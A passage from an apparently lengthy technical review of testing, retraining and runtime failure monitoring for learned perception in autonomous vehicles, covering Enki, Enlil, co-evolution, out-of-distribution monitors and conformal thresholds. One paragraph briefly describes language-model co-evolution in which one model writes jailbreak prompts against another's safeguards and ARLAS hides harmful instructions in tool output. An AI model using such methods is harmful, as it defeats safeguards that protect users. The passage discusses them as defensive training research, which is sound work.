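|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 4.70 | 0.96 | 3.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 4.99 | 1.68 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raindrop | 2.93 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | All combined | 2.67 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| KITTI | Brightness | 1.42 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| KITTI | Contrast | 2.59 | 0.65 | 1.94 |
| KITTI | Raindrop | 1.19 | 2.38 | −1.19 |
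| KITTI | All combined | 5.76 | 1.51 | 4.25 |

For CIFAR-10 brightness, random contexts supply about 80% of the gain. Their share ranges from 66% to 83% across the four CIFAR-10 conditions, and from 49% to 75% for KITTI, excluding raindrops. Random contexts need no search, so a developer with little time could start with them and get most of the benefit. Enki's contexts increase the gain in every row, but one test set comes from the same archive that Enki's networks trained on, which probably gives those networks an advantage.

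The KITTI raindrop figures conflict with Langford's text. They imply that random retraining made the detector less robust than no retraining, but he writes that random contexts improved robustness and that the original networks were the least robust. One possible explanation is that the table swaps the figures for random retraining and no retraining. If so, random retraining would supply half of the gain, which would fit his text.

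The KITTI figures also seem to rest on very few runs. In a paired t-test, t equals the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, times the square root of the number of pairs. For Enki against the original detector in rain, Langford reports a mean of 1.19, a standard deviation of 0.24 and a t of 7.02, which implies two pairs. The same calculation gives two pairs for five of the eight KITTI comparisons, three to five for the others, and five to seven for CIFAR-10, although Langford says he ran at least ten trials. He reports p-values of 0.05 or less throughout, but one more pair of runs could change the KITTI results considerably. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that searched contexts add to the gain from random ones.

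### Tuning a throttle controller

The same approach works for components that do not learn from data. *Applying evolution and novelty search to enhance the resilience of autonomous systems* (Langford, Simon and colleagues, 2019) combines an ordinary evolutionary search with novelty search. In his dissertation, Langford calls the combination Evo-Enki and applies it in simulation to the throttle controller of EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale truck.

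The controller sets the truck's throttle from the error between its speed and a target speed, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Three constants weight these quantities, and a fourth limits the accumulated error. Evo-Enki first evolves constants that keep the error small on a given target-speed signal. Enki then looks for signals that make the controller behave in different ways, and Evo-Enki repeats the first search with some of these signals added.

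Enki found harder signals than random generation did. With the default constants, the mean squared error was 2.430 on 1,250 signals from Enki and 1.047 on 1,250 random ones. Langford then tested three sets of constants on 2,489 further signals from Enki, each 60 seconds long with speeds up to 10 metres a second:

| Constants | Mean squared error | Square root, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.672 | 1.63 |
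| Tuned on one signal | 2.250 | 1.50 |
| Tuned on that signal and five from Enki | 2.148 | 1.47 |

On the signal used for the first tuning, the error fell 97%, from 0.528 to 0.018. Over the 2,489 signals, the same constants reduced it by only 16%, so most of the improvement did not carry over to other signals. Adding Enki's five signals reduced the error by another 4.5%.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Langford found that the tuned controller still had trouble slowing the truck when it could not use the brakes, and no choice of throttle constants can make a coasting truck stop sooner. Like unavoidable crashes, signals that no controller could follow add to the error but give no information about how to improve the controller.

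The 4.5% difference is also too small to trust without repeated trials, which the study lacks. The second tuning more than tripled the weight on the current error and raised the weight on its rate of change about eightfold, so the two tuned controllers differ greatly despite their close scores. Another run of the same search might produce different constants and a slightly better or worse score. A heavy weight on the rate of change also tends to amplify sensor noise, which could matter on the physical truck. Langford left testing on that truck for later.

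The first tuning took about 12 hours for 625 candidates, and a run of Enki took about five hours. If tuning time grows in proportion to the number of signals, tuning on six signals one after another would take about three days, which is practical for four constants. But a driving network has millions of adjustable values, and developers train it by computing how to change each value instead of evolving them all.

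### Letting the system and its tests evolve together

Enki selected the 2,489 signals by how the default controller responded to them. They are a fair sample of the problems that controller has, but the controller with the new constants may have weaknesses on signals that the default handled well. To find these weaknesses, the developer would have to run Enki again on the new controller and then tune it again. Repeating this cycle leads to co-evolution, in which the system and its tests keep changing in response to each other.

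In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2018), Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues argue that a learning system needs tests that change along with it. Any limited set of tests can bias the system towards those tests, much as a network can overfit its training data. Once the system has trained on the hard cases found so far, the search has to find harder ones. *The Scenario Coevolution Paradigm* (2020) extends the proposal to large development projects, where people also improve the system, and demonstrates its techniques on a small simulated factory.

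Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, ran the cycle automatically in such a factory. An agent moves around a grid of seven by eight squares and has to take five items to the right workstations in the right order. Four obstacles stand in its way, and only their positions vary. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, while an evolutionary algorithm looks for awkward obstacle layouts:

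1. The agent trains on every layout in the current population.
2. The algorithm scores each layout by the total reward that the current agent earns in it. Lower is better for the layout.
3. The algorithm evolves the layouts for a few generations, and the agent trains on the new ones.

Gabor and colleagues report that this agent outperformed one trained by conventional reinforcement learning, in random layouts as well as in the hard ones. They call this the exam effect, because a student who can solve the hard problems can usually solve the easy ones too. They also cite an experiment by Pinto and colleagues in which a second agent learned to disturb a simulated walker during training. The walker then performed better even without disturbances.

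The exam effect depends on hard cases requiring the same skills as easy ones. This is plausible in the factory, because every layout is a navigation problem with four obstacles, and there are fewer than 370,000 ways to place four identical obstacles on 56 squares. It is less plausible for a camera, because learning to find cyclists behind large drops gives a detector no practice with glare, which is not an easier version of the same problem.

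### Cycling and impossible tests

Co-evolution can cycle through the same failures. If a search finds that a detector fails behind large drops, the developer retrains it on drops, and the next search may find failures in the dark. If the developer then replaces the drops with dark scenes in the next round of training, the detector may lose what it learned about drops, and a later search will find those failures again. Each round looks like progress because the detector improves on the newest tests.

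In 2018, Gabor and colleagues proposed keeping valid tests from earlier stages and running them on every later version. This shows when an old weakness has returned, although the collection takes longer to run as it grows. The equivalent for retraining is to mix contexts from every archive so far instead of using only the latest archive.

Like the worst-case searches for crashes, a search for layouts with the lowest reward tends to produce impossible tests, from which the agent learns nothing. In the factory, Gabor and colleagues check whether obstacles block off a workstation and exclude such layouts from both evolution and random sampling. Checking for a path through a small grid is easy, but it is much harder to decide whether any driver could have avoided a crash, or whether anyone could see the pedestrian in a dark image.

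POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) limits difficulty in a different way. It evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers, pairing each course with a walker. It keeps only courses of suitable difficulty for the current walkers, so it discards a course with a wall that none of them can climb. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, because a gait developed on one course may get past an obstacle where another walker is stuck. POET built its own sequences of increasingly difficult courses for learning to walk this way. *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2023) criticizes work of this kind for having been evaluated only in simplified settings, such as two-legged walkers or a single opponent, which fall short of what driving requires.

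PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues published in 2020, avoids fixed limits on difficulty. It trains two agents in each environment and rewards the environment's designer for the difference between their scores, called regret. The designer and the second agent both try to make regret large, and the agent in training tries to make it small. Three invented environments show the effect:

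| Environment | Agent in training | Second agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 2 | 9 | 7 |

A search for the lowest score would choose the sealed room, while PAIRED's designer would choose the narrow gap, because the second agent has got through it. However, the second agent's performance is only a substitute for the best possible performance. If both agents fail in a solvable environment, its estimated regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for proposing it.

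The timing of difficult scenarios also matters when training a driving agent. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trains an agent against SAGE, a generator that uses the agent's recent drives to design traffic that targets its current weaknesses. Frequent aggressive scenarios at the start can destabilise training, so SAGE gradually increases both their frequency and their aggressiveness. The agent learns to handle common deviations before it faces dangerous manoeuvres.

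Developers of language models now use the same pattern. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes methods in which one model writes jailbreak prompts to get around another model's safeguards, while the other learns to refuse them. A method called ARLAS also hides harmful instructions in the tool output that the model reads. Each side's progress makes the other's task harder, as in the factory.

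### Accuracy on ordinary images

Training on altered images may make a network worse on clean ones. The network has a limited number of adjustable values, and features that help it handle raindrops may not be the most useful on a clear day. With half of its training images altered, it also trains on half as many clean images in the same time.

The factory agent and Pinto's walker both improved under ordinary conditions, so a loss is not inevitable. But both tasks involve movement, so the results may not carry over to an object detector. Langford measured the retrained networks on both clean and altered images, but tested only the differences in robustness for statistical significance. A gain in robustness doesn't rule out a loss of recall in clear weather, and a network can gain robustness by becoming less confident on clean images, as with network B above. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario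 Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* evaluates its driving agent on both normal and adversarial traffic, which is the comparison a developer needs.

How much loss is acceptable depends on how common the condition is. Suppose retraining costs a detector one percentage point of recall in clear weather and adds 15 points in rain. If f is the share of objects the car meets in rain, the overall change is

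15f − (1 − f)

This is positive only if f is more than 1/16, or about 6%. In a dry region where f is lower, the retrained detector would miss more objects over a year than the original.

It might still be the safer choice if the clear-weather misses last only a frame each, while a drop on the lens hides the same cyclist for several seconds. Average recall counts both kinds of miss equally, so a test over whole drives would be more useful here. The share of altered images can also be adjusted, with Langford's 50% as a starting point for comparison. Training several networks with different shares would show how much clear-weather recall is lost for each point of recall gained in the rain.

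### Overfitting to the simulated condition

A network can also learn features of the simulation that real weather lacks. Langford's simulated drops are all circular, so a retrained detector may rely on their regular outline and do no better behind a real drop with an irregular shape. Fuzzing the position and size of the simulated drops would not help, because they would all still be circles.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) gave an early warning of this kind about adversarial examples. The usual fix was to generate such examples with an algorithm, add them to the training set and train again. Using a separate measure of robustness, the paper found evidence that networks retrained this way can overfit to adversarial examples. Its experiments included small networks for handwritten digits and did not involve weather, but the problem is similar. If the same program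 generates both the training and the test conditions, a high score may mean only that the network has learned patterns specific to that program.

Newer methods generate fresh scenarios throughout training. SAGE adjusts them to the agent's current behaviour, which makes it harder for the agent to memorise a fixed set. This adjustment does not remove errors shared by all the scenarios. If every simulated car brakes too gently, an agent can adapt to gentle braking however often the traffic changes.

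For the detector, a small experiment could separate the two kinds of improvement. A team would photograph the same streets with a dry lens and with real water on it, then compare the original and retrained networks on simulated and real drops. If the retrained network gains ten points of recall on simulated drops and nine on real ones, the reality gap has done little harm. If it gains ten points on simulated drops but only one on real ones, it has mostly learned about the simulator. The team has to keep the real images out of the training set until the comparison is finished.

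### Conditions outside the search

Even if the simulation of raindrops is perfect, retraining on them may not help with fog or frost. Langford's experiments don't test this, because they retrain and test on the same kinds of condition. The throttle experiment gives slight evidence that improvements may not carry over, even between target speeds for the same simulated truck. SAGE's adversarial test scenarios come from the generator it uses in training, with the level of aggression fixed, so good results on them would be weak evidence that it can handle dangers the generator never produces.

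Developers can test transfer by leaving conditions out of retraining. They might retrain a detector on brightness, contrast and raindrops, test it on fog, and then repeat this with each of the other three conditions left out. Real photographs of fog and snow, such as those that Mahin and colleagues used, would make the test stricter. If recall in the omitted condition hardly changes, the archive has improved the detector only for conditions that somebody had already thought to simulate.

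Developers can also prepare a system for too many situations. Gabor and colleagues point out that an installed system usually meets only a small part of the situations its developers trained it for, and often meets some that they left out because they were wrong about a detail of the real world. Developers therefore have to decide how closely to fit a system to the situations they can simulate. A less specialised system has more room to adapt after delivery, but it starts out less prepared for the conditions its developers foresaw.

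## Predicting during operation that a learned component will fail

Retraining makes a detector miss fewer people, but it will still miss some. Developers can count the misses on a test set because its images are labelled. A car on the road has no labels, so it needs a monitor that uses the camera image, the values inside the network or the network's output to infer when recall has probably fallen.

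### Why a network's own confidence is a weak alarm

The cheapest evidence is the confidence that a classifier attaches to its answer. The network computes a score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a category = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

Softmax converts scores of 6 for "car", 1 for "deer" and 0 for "ship" into a confidence of 99% in "car". Training raises the score of the correct category on the training images, but it doesn't determine the scores on images unlike them. Softmax always divides the whole probability among the known categories, so a picture of something else can also get a confidence of 99% in "car".

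When an object detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and therefore no confidence score to check. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call such misses silent failures. Networks that steer a car may provide no confidence score at all. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, often used in driving experiments, outputs only a steering angle.

### How Enlil trains a behaviour oracle

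Langford's tool Enlil trains a second network, the behaviour oracle, to predict from the camera image how well the detector will perform. The developer describes the simulated conditions and their ranges, as for Enki, and also defines behaviour categories. Langford used three, based on how a condition changes recall over a set of validation images:

- Expected object misdetection: recall for all objects falls by more than 5%.
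- Expected pedestrian misdetection: overall recall stays within that limit, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%.
- Expected successful detection: recall stays within both limits.

The strict pedestrian limit makes the category hard to measure. In a sample with 200 pedestrians, 1% is two people, so a few borderline detections can change which category a condition falls into.

Enlil then runs a novelty search for each category and fills archives of equal size. Each search discards candidates outside its category and scores novelty by comparing the settings of the condition as well as the detector's behaviour. Unlike Enki, which looks for conditions that affect the detector differently, Enlil looks for conditions that differ in appearance but have the same effect. For example, one archive might hold both a large, blurred drop at the left edge and a smaller, sharper one in the middle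 if both make the detector miss pedestrians.

The oracle learns from training images with the archived conditions applied. It has four parts, which process an image in turn:

1. The isolation part separates the disturbance, such as a raindrop, from the scene.
2. The feature part reduces the disturbance to a set of learned features.
3. The context part uses these features to estimate the settings of the condition, such as the drop's position, radius and blur.
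4. The behaviour part predicts the category from the estimated settings.

Enlil trains the behaviour part alone, freezes it, and then trains the whole network to estimate the settings accurately. Langford chose this order so that the features would describe the disturbance and not be shaped directly by the category labels.

A warning from the oracle therefore includes a reason, such as a large drop near the centre of the lens. Langford's MoDALAS framework uses such predictions to check whether a vehicle meets its requirements while it is running. However, the category describes a condition's average effect over many images. A drop at the edge may be harmless on average but hide the only child in the current scene, and a large central drop will raise an alarm even on an empty road.

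### How well the oracle predicts

Langford tested Enlil on KITTI and on the Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of street images. Without added weather, his detectors had a recall of 88% on KITTI and 95% on Waymo. For pedestrians and cyclists, recall was 70% on KITTI and 91% on Waymo. This table compares how many Enlil contexts and how many random contexts are needed to fill an archive of 1,200 with equal numbers in each category. The ratios give the mix of object misdetection, pedestrian misdetection and successful detection among the random contexts.

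| Data | Condition | Ratio in random contexts | Contexts needed, Enlil | Contexts needed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Fog | 19:1:6 | 1,691 | 15,285 |
| KITTI | Lens flare | 1:1:13 | 1,431 | 6,286 |
| KITTI | Raindrop | 1:1:4 | 1,428 | 2,712 |
| KITTI | Rainfall | 19:1:1 | 1,581 | 8,581 |
| Waymo | Fog | 6:2:1 | 1,437 | 3,650 |
| Waymo | Lens flare | 1:8:50 | 1,409 | 24,233 |
| Waymo | Raindrop | 1:3:16 | 1,421 | 8,103 |
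| Waymo | Rainfall | 9:1:1 | 1,473 | 4,362 |

Langford writes that random sampling would need more than ten times as many raindrop contexts to find a comparable number of failures. He bases this on one plotted example with two categories. In the table, the factor for raindrops is 1.9 on KITTI and 5.7 on Waymo. The only factor above ten is 17, for lens flare on Waymo. The figures for random sampling are also projections from the observed ratios. Enlil's search took about an hour longer per trial than random sampling, which matters little before release.

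The searches kept most of what they evaluated. For raindrops on KITTI, 1,200 of 1,428 candidates entered the archive, which left little room to select for variety. Much of the saving probably comes from breeding new contexts from ones already in the right category.

The next table shows the accuracy of oracles trained on archives of 1,200 contexts. The middle columns give Enlil's accuracy for each category, and the means weight the three categories equally.

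| Data | Condition | Object misdetection | Pedestrian misdetection | Successful detection | Mean, Enlil | Mean, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Fog | 98.5% | 90.1% | 76.4% | 88.3% | 63.4% |
| KITTI | Lens flare | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| KITTI | Raindrop | 89.3% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% |
| KITTI | Rainfall | 89.7% | 73.3% | 27.3% | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| Waymo | Fog | 97.8% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 85.1% | 79.8% |
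| Waymo | Lens flare | 80.4% | 40.3% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Waymo | Raindrop | 77.0% | 52.8% | 88.4% | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Waymo | Rainfall | 82.1% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 59.6% | 49.4% |

Langford also tried archives of 300 and 600 contexts. Over all 24 comparisons, Enlil's oracle had the higher mean accuracy in 23 and tied in one. Its advantage was often largest with little data. On Waymo, the oracle that used 300 random raindrop contexts put almost every image in the "successful detection" category and scored 33.3%, the same as a program that always gives that answer.

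Part of this advantage may come simply from balanced training data rather than from novelty search. Networks trained on very uneven categories tend to neglect the rare ones, and Langford trained the comparison oracles on random contexts in their natural proportions. A developer could address this without novelty search by sampling at random until all categories are full, or by giving rare cases more weight in training. Comparing Enlil with an equally balanced random archive would show how much the variety of its contexts adds.

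On KITTI, the oracle classified only 27.3% of images with harmless rainfall as harmless, so in practice it would raise a false alarm on nearly three quarters of such images. These tests all used simulated weather. Langford also tested the oracle on two Waymo photographs with real raindrops on the lens. It correctly predicted possible interference in both, but two photographs are too few to estimate its accuracy.

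### Monitors that look for unfamiliar images

Enlil needs a simulation of every condition that the oracle should recognise, but out-of-distribution detection needs only ordinary data. Its monitor learns what the training images are like and raises an alarm when a new image differs too much from them.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which trains an autoencoder on images from ordinary driving. The autoencoder's error in reconstructing each new camera image is the alarm score. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors from ordinary drives and sets the alarm threshold at a value that only a small share of them should exceed. In a driving simulator, it predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead.

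SelfOracle predicts failures without examining the network that drives the car. It assumes that the network works on familiar images and fails on unfamiliar ones, because the network and SelfOracle's own model learned from the same data.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) disputes this assumption. It distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data, from out-of-model-scope inputs, which the network gets wrong. A network may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones.

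In one of their examples, a classifier gets 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, but only 80.4% after the images are brightened by a factor of two. Suppose that a monitor sees 1,000 images of each kind, rejects all the brightened ones and accepts all the ordinary ones. It rejects about 804 images that the classifier gets right and accepts 63 that the classifier gets wrong. Although the monitor detects unfamiliar images perfectly, the classifier is wrong about only 20% of the images it rejects, and the monitor misses 24% of the classifier's errors.

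Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect monitor in 54 scenarios. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects from categories the classifier didn't know, so that every answer about them was wrong, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of all errors, and it missed more with altered images. The researchers therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, under which a good monitor accepts every correct prediction, however unusual the input.

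Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude. Another checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges lie within the usual range of the training images. The last looks inside the network and raises an alarm if the values there differ from those recorded during correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table gives percentages of all images:

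| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position rules | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors, and together they caught nearly half, so they mostly caught different ones. But they also rejected many images in which the network had found the runway correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good results are not yet fit for safety-critical systems. Monitoring the network's internals caught about as many errors as the other methods with less than half as many false alarms, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument for targeting errors directly.

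Zimmermann and colleagues train their monitor on examples of failure, as Enlil does. They label an image unsafe if the detector misses at least one person in it. Their method, KGFP, compares the detector's internal values with a summary of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two small encoders each turn one of these into a list of 64 numbers, and KGFP measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone.

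On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall. Among the images that KGFP accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5%. With three methods for detecting unfamiliar input, set to the same rate, the figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%. KGFP raises recall by rejecting difficult images, not by finding more people, so the car still has to handle the images that KGFP rejects.

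KGFP's lead shrank on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted images was 71.4% with KGFP, 66.1% without a monitor and 68.3% with the best detector of unfamiliar input. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including paintings and cartoons, average recall was 34.2% with KGFP, 29.1% without a monitor and 32.8% with the best such detector. Two of these detectors did better than KGFP on sketches. Examples of failure clearly help on images like those in training, but the advantage is much smaller on other images.

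### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. They usually have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. If five networks output steering angles of 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0° and 2.0°, training probably led them all to the same response. If they output 2°, −5°, 8°, 0° and −3°, the training data probably didn't determine the response to that image. The system uses the average as the steering command and the variance as the alarm score.

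Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. It runs the network many times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the output varies.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that most influence the driving network. The data came from a simulated lane-keeping car and included 265 failures, some in bad weather and some in sunshine with deliberately faulty driving networks. The table averages results over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicts.

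| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% |

The ensemble of five was also the fastest method, at 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. But the driving networks are small, at under 5 MB each. Running five copies of a large object detector could be too slow or need too much computing power for a car.

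The faulty driving networks show the weakness of a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images. They were tested in sunny weather, as in training, and SelfOracle predicted only 41% of their failures three seconds ahead, compared with 81% for the ensemble of five. The gap was much smaller in extreme weather, where SelfOracle predicted 89% of failures and the ensemble 100%.

These figures probably overstate the ensembles' performance. Grewal and colleagues chose the best configurations and thresholds using the same data they report results on. They also reused recordings from earlier experiments, so the ensembles scored images from drives steered by other networks. The experiment shows that networks disagree about images recorded shortly before a failure, but it doesn't directly test whether an ensemble can predict its own failures.

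The networks in an ensemble can also agree and be wrong. If all five learned from clear images, they may all miss the same cyclist behind a raindrop, and the variance will be low. The method assumes that the networks make different errors, which shared training data make less likely.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Every monitor that produces a score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one with a mathematical guarantee, whichever method produced the score. The developer records n successful drives that played no part in training, takes the highest alarm score from each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position

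k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 drives and α = 5%, k is 95. If the next successful drive comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. Five of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for the whole drive.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few drives. With 20 drives, an ordinary 95% cut-off would be the 19th-lowest score, and a new drive would have a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5%, of exceeding it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits this correction and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *FailureSpot* (2026), another such detector, let the threshold vary during a task because scores can rise and fall even when a robot works normally.

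The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the recorded drives and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. If all the recorded drives were in dry weather, a drive in the rain breaks this condition. The alarm may then sound on every wet day, even when the detector is working well.

A limit on false alarms also does not determine how many failures the monitor will catch, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that a corresponding limit on misses would require examples of failure, which its method, FIPER, deliberately avoids using. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets a limit on misses. In its simulations, the share of unsafe flights with no alert at least 0.25 seconds before the failure stayed below that limit.

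Enlil's archives contain plenty of simulated failures, but these aren't exchangeable with failures on the road, because the search chose them for variety.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a car meets 10,000 situations and its detector fails in 100 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of the failures raises 90 true alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 5% of the other 9,900 situations, that adds 495 false alarms, and only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

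In general, if b is the share of situations in which the detector fails, d the share of failures that the monitor detects and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises this share to about 65%. Combining two monitors can push it either way. The last two rows of the table assume two monitors with 90% detection and 5% false alarms whose errors are independent:

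| Monitor | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 5% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| One, 0.5% false alarms | 90 | 10 | about 50 | 65% |
| Two, either can raise the alarm | 99 | 1 | 965 | 9% |
| Two, both must agree | 81 | 19 | 25 | 77% |

Dario and colleagues let any one of their monitors reject an image, which catches more errors but also rejects more good results. FIPER predicts failure only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain, because an unfamiliar observation alone often doesn't lead to failure.

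For raindrops on KITTI images, Enlil's oracle wrongly flags 11.7% of the harmless ones. If one image in 100 is a failure and the oracle detects 90% of failures, only about 7% of its alarms will be correct. Langford tested it on images with simulated weather, so the false-alarm rate on clear days could be lower. The 96% precision of Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of 50 networks also depends on their test data, which contain far more failures than ordinary driving would.

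The unit in which false alarms are counted also matters. At a rate of 0.5% per image, a camera that takes 20 images a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring an alarm on three images in a row would remove isolated errors but delay the alarm by about a tenth of a second. It would not remove a false alarm caused by a harmless drop that stays on the lens. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the system responds, since slowing down slightly for no reason is less serious than stopping on a motorway.

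### When the oracle meets something new

The oracle is also a learned component, so it can fail for the same reason as the detector. Enlil trains it on simulated fog, lens flare, raindrops and rainfall, and that training doesn't determine what it will predict when frost covers the lens. A third network could monitor the oracle, but it too would have learned from limited data, as would any network added after it.

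When Dario and colleagues added severe noise to the runway images, the network made errors on 81.6% of them. The monitor that uses the network's internal values had performed best on ordinary images, but it now caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, because the noise had disturbed those values as well as the network's output.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful as long as it fails on different inputs from the detector, but its usefulness depends on the conditions. Suppose that, in conditions like those in training, the detector fails in 1% of situations and the monitor catches 90% of these failures. Then only 0.1% of situations contain an unnoticed failure. If frost makes the detector fail half the time and the monitor catches only a tenth of these failures, 45% of frosty situations contain an unnoticed failure.

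Zimmermann and colleagues argue that KGFP gives a warning by default, because the two lists of 64 numbers should no longer match if either the detector or DINO meets something new. Two random lists of that length are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √64, or 0.125. KGFP accepts an image only if the similarity is above 0.843, nearly seven standard deviations from zero, so two random lists would practically never pass.

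However, trained encoders may still produce matching lists for an unfamiliar image, because their outputs aren't random. KGFP's score for separating safe from unsafe images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92.9 on ordinary photographs to 80.3 on the unfamiliar kinds. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that images far outside DINO's training could reduce performance. KGFP therefore relies on DINO's much broader training, which makes unfamiliar images rarer but can't rule them out.

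A simple check can also run before the learned monitor. In the noise test, Dario and colleagues' check of four image properties caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Such a check has few parts, and engineers can examine each one, but it can miss errors. With a moderate frosted blur, the runway network made errors on 38.6% of images, and the check caught errors on only 6.0% of all images. Adding the monitor inside the network raised this to 11.2%, so more than two thirds of the errors still went undetected.

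Developers can derive a monitor from the rest of the system instead of training one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a taxiway. They model only the controller and the aircraft's movement, not the network. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states, such as leaving the taxiway, and calculates which sequences of network outputs would keep the aircraft safe. During operation, the monitor checks whether the actual outputs form such a sequence. The monitor is not trained on data, so unfamiliar images cannot mislead it.

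The proof depends on accurate models of the controller and the aircraft, so it would not hold on a wet taxiway where the wheels slip more than the model allows. The monitor may also be overcautious. It usually has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to reject any sequence of outputs that could be unsafe, even if the outputs are correct. The approach is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector, because an empty list of pedestrians is the correct output on an empty road. A rule that checks only the output can't distinguish that road from one where a raindrop on the lens hides a person.

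## The self-adaptation loop: choosing and carrying out a response

A warning that the detector is probably missing people helps only if the car responds in time. Self-adaptive systems usually organise the response as a MAPE-K loop, named after its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge they share. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described the loop in 2003 as part of the company's work on autonomic computing.

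### The loop with a raindrop on the lens

The loop belongs to the managing system, the software that watches and adjusts the rest of the car. Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces*, set out what each step does. With a raindrop on the lens, the steps might look like this:

1. The monitor collects data about the car and its surroundings, such as the camera image, the speed, the behaviour oracle's latest prediction and whether the driver is watching the road.
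2. The analyser determines whether the car needs to adapt. If so, it estimates the effect of each available change, such as how much sooner the car could stop from a lower speed.
3. The planner picks the best change and puts the actions in order, for example warning the driver before braking.
4. The executor carries out the actions.

The shared knowledge includes the car's goals, its current mode, the available responses and a record of recent predictions. After each response, the loop starts again, so the next readings show whether the change worked.

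The analyser has to infer the condition from uncertain evidence. Since most alarms can be false when failures are rare, a single alarm is weak grounds for an emergency stop. A radar echo with no matching object in the detector's output is better evidence, because a water drop on the camera lens doesn't affect the radar.

Developers usually prepare the responses before release, as adaptation tactics. Each tactic has a condition for use, a list of actions and an intended effect. A car with an oracle like Langford's might have these four:

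| Tactic | Condition for use | Actions | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
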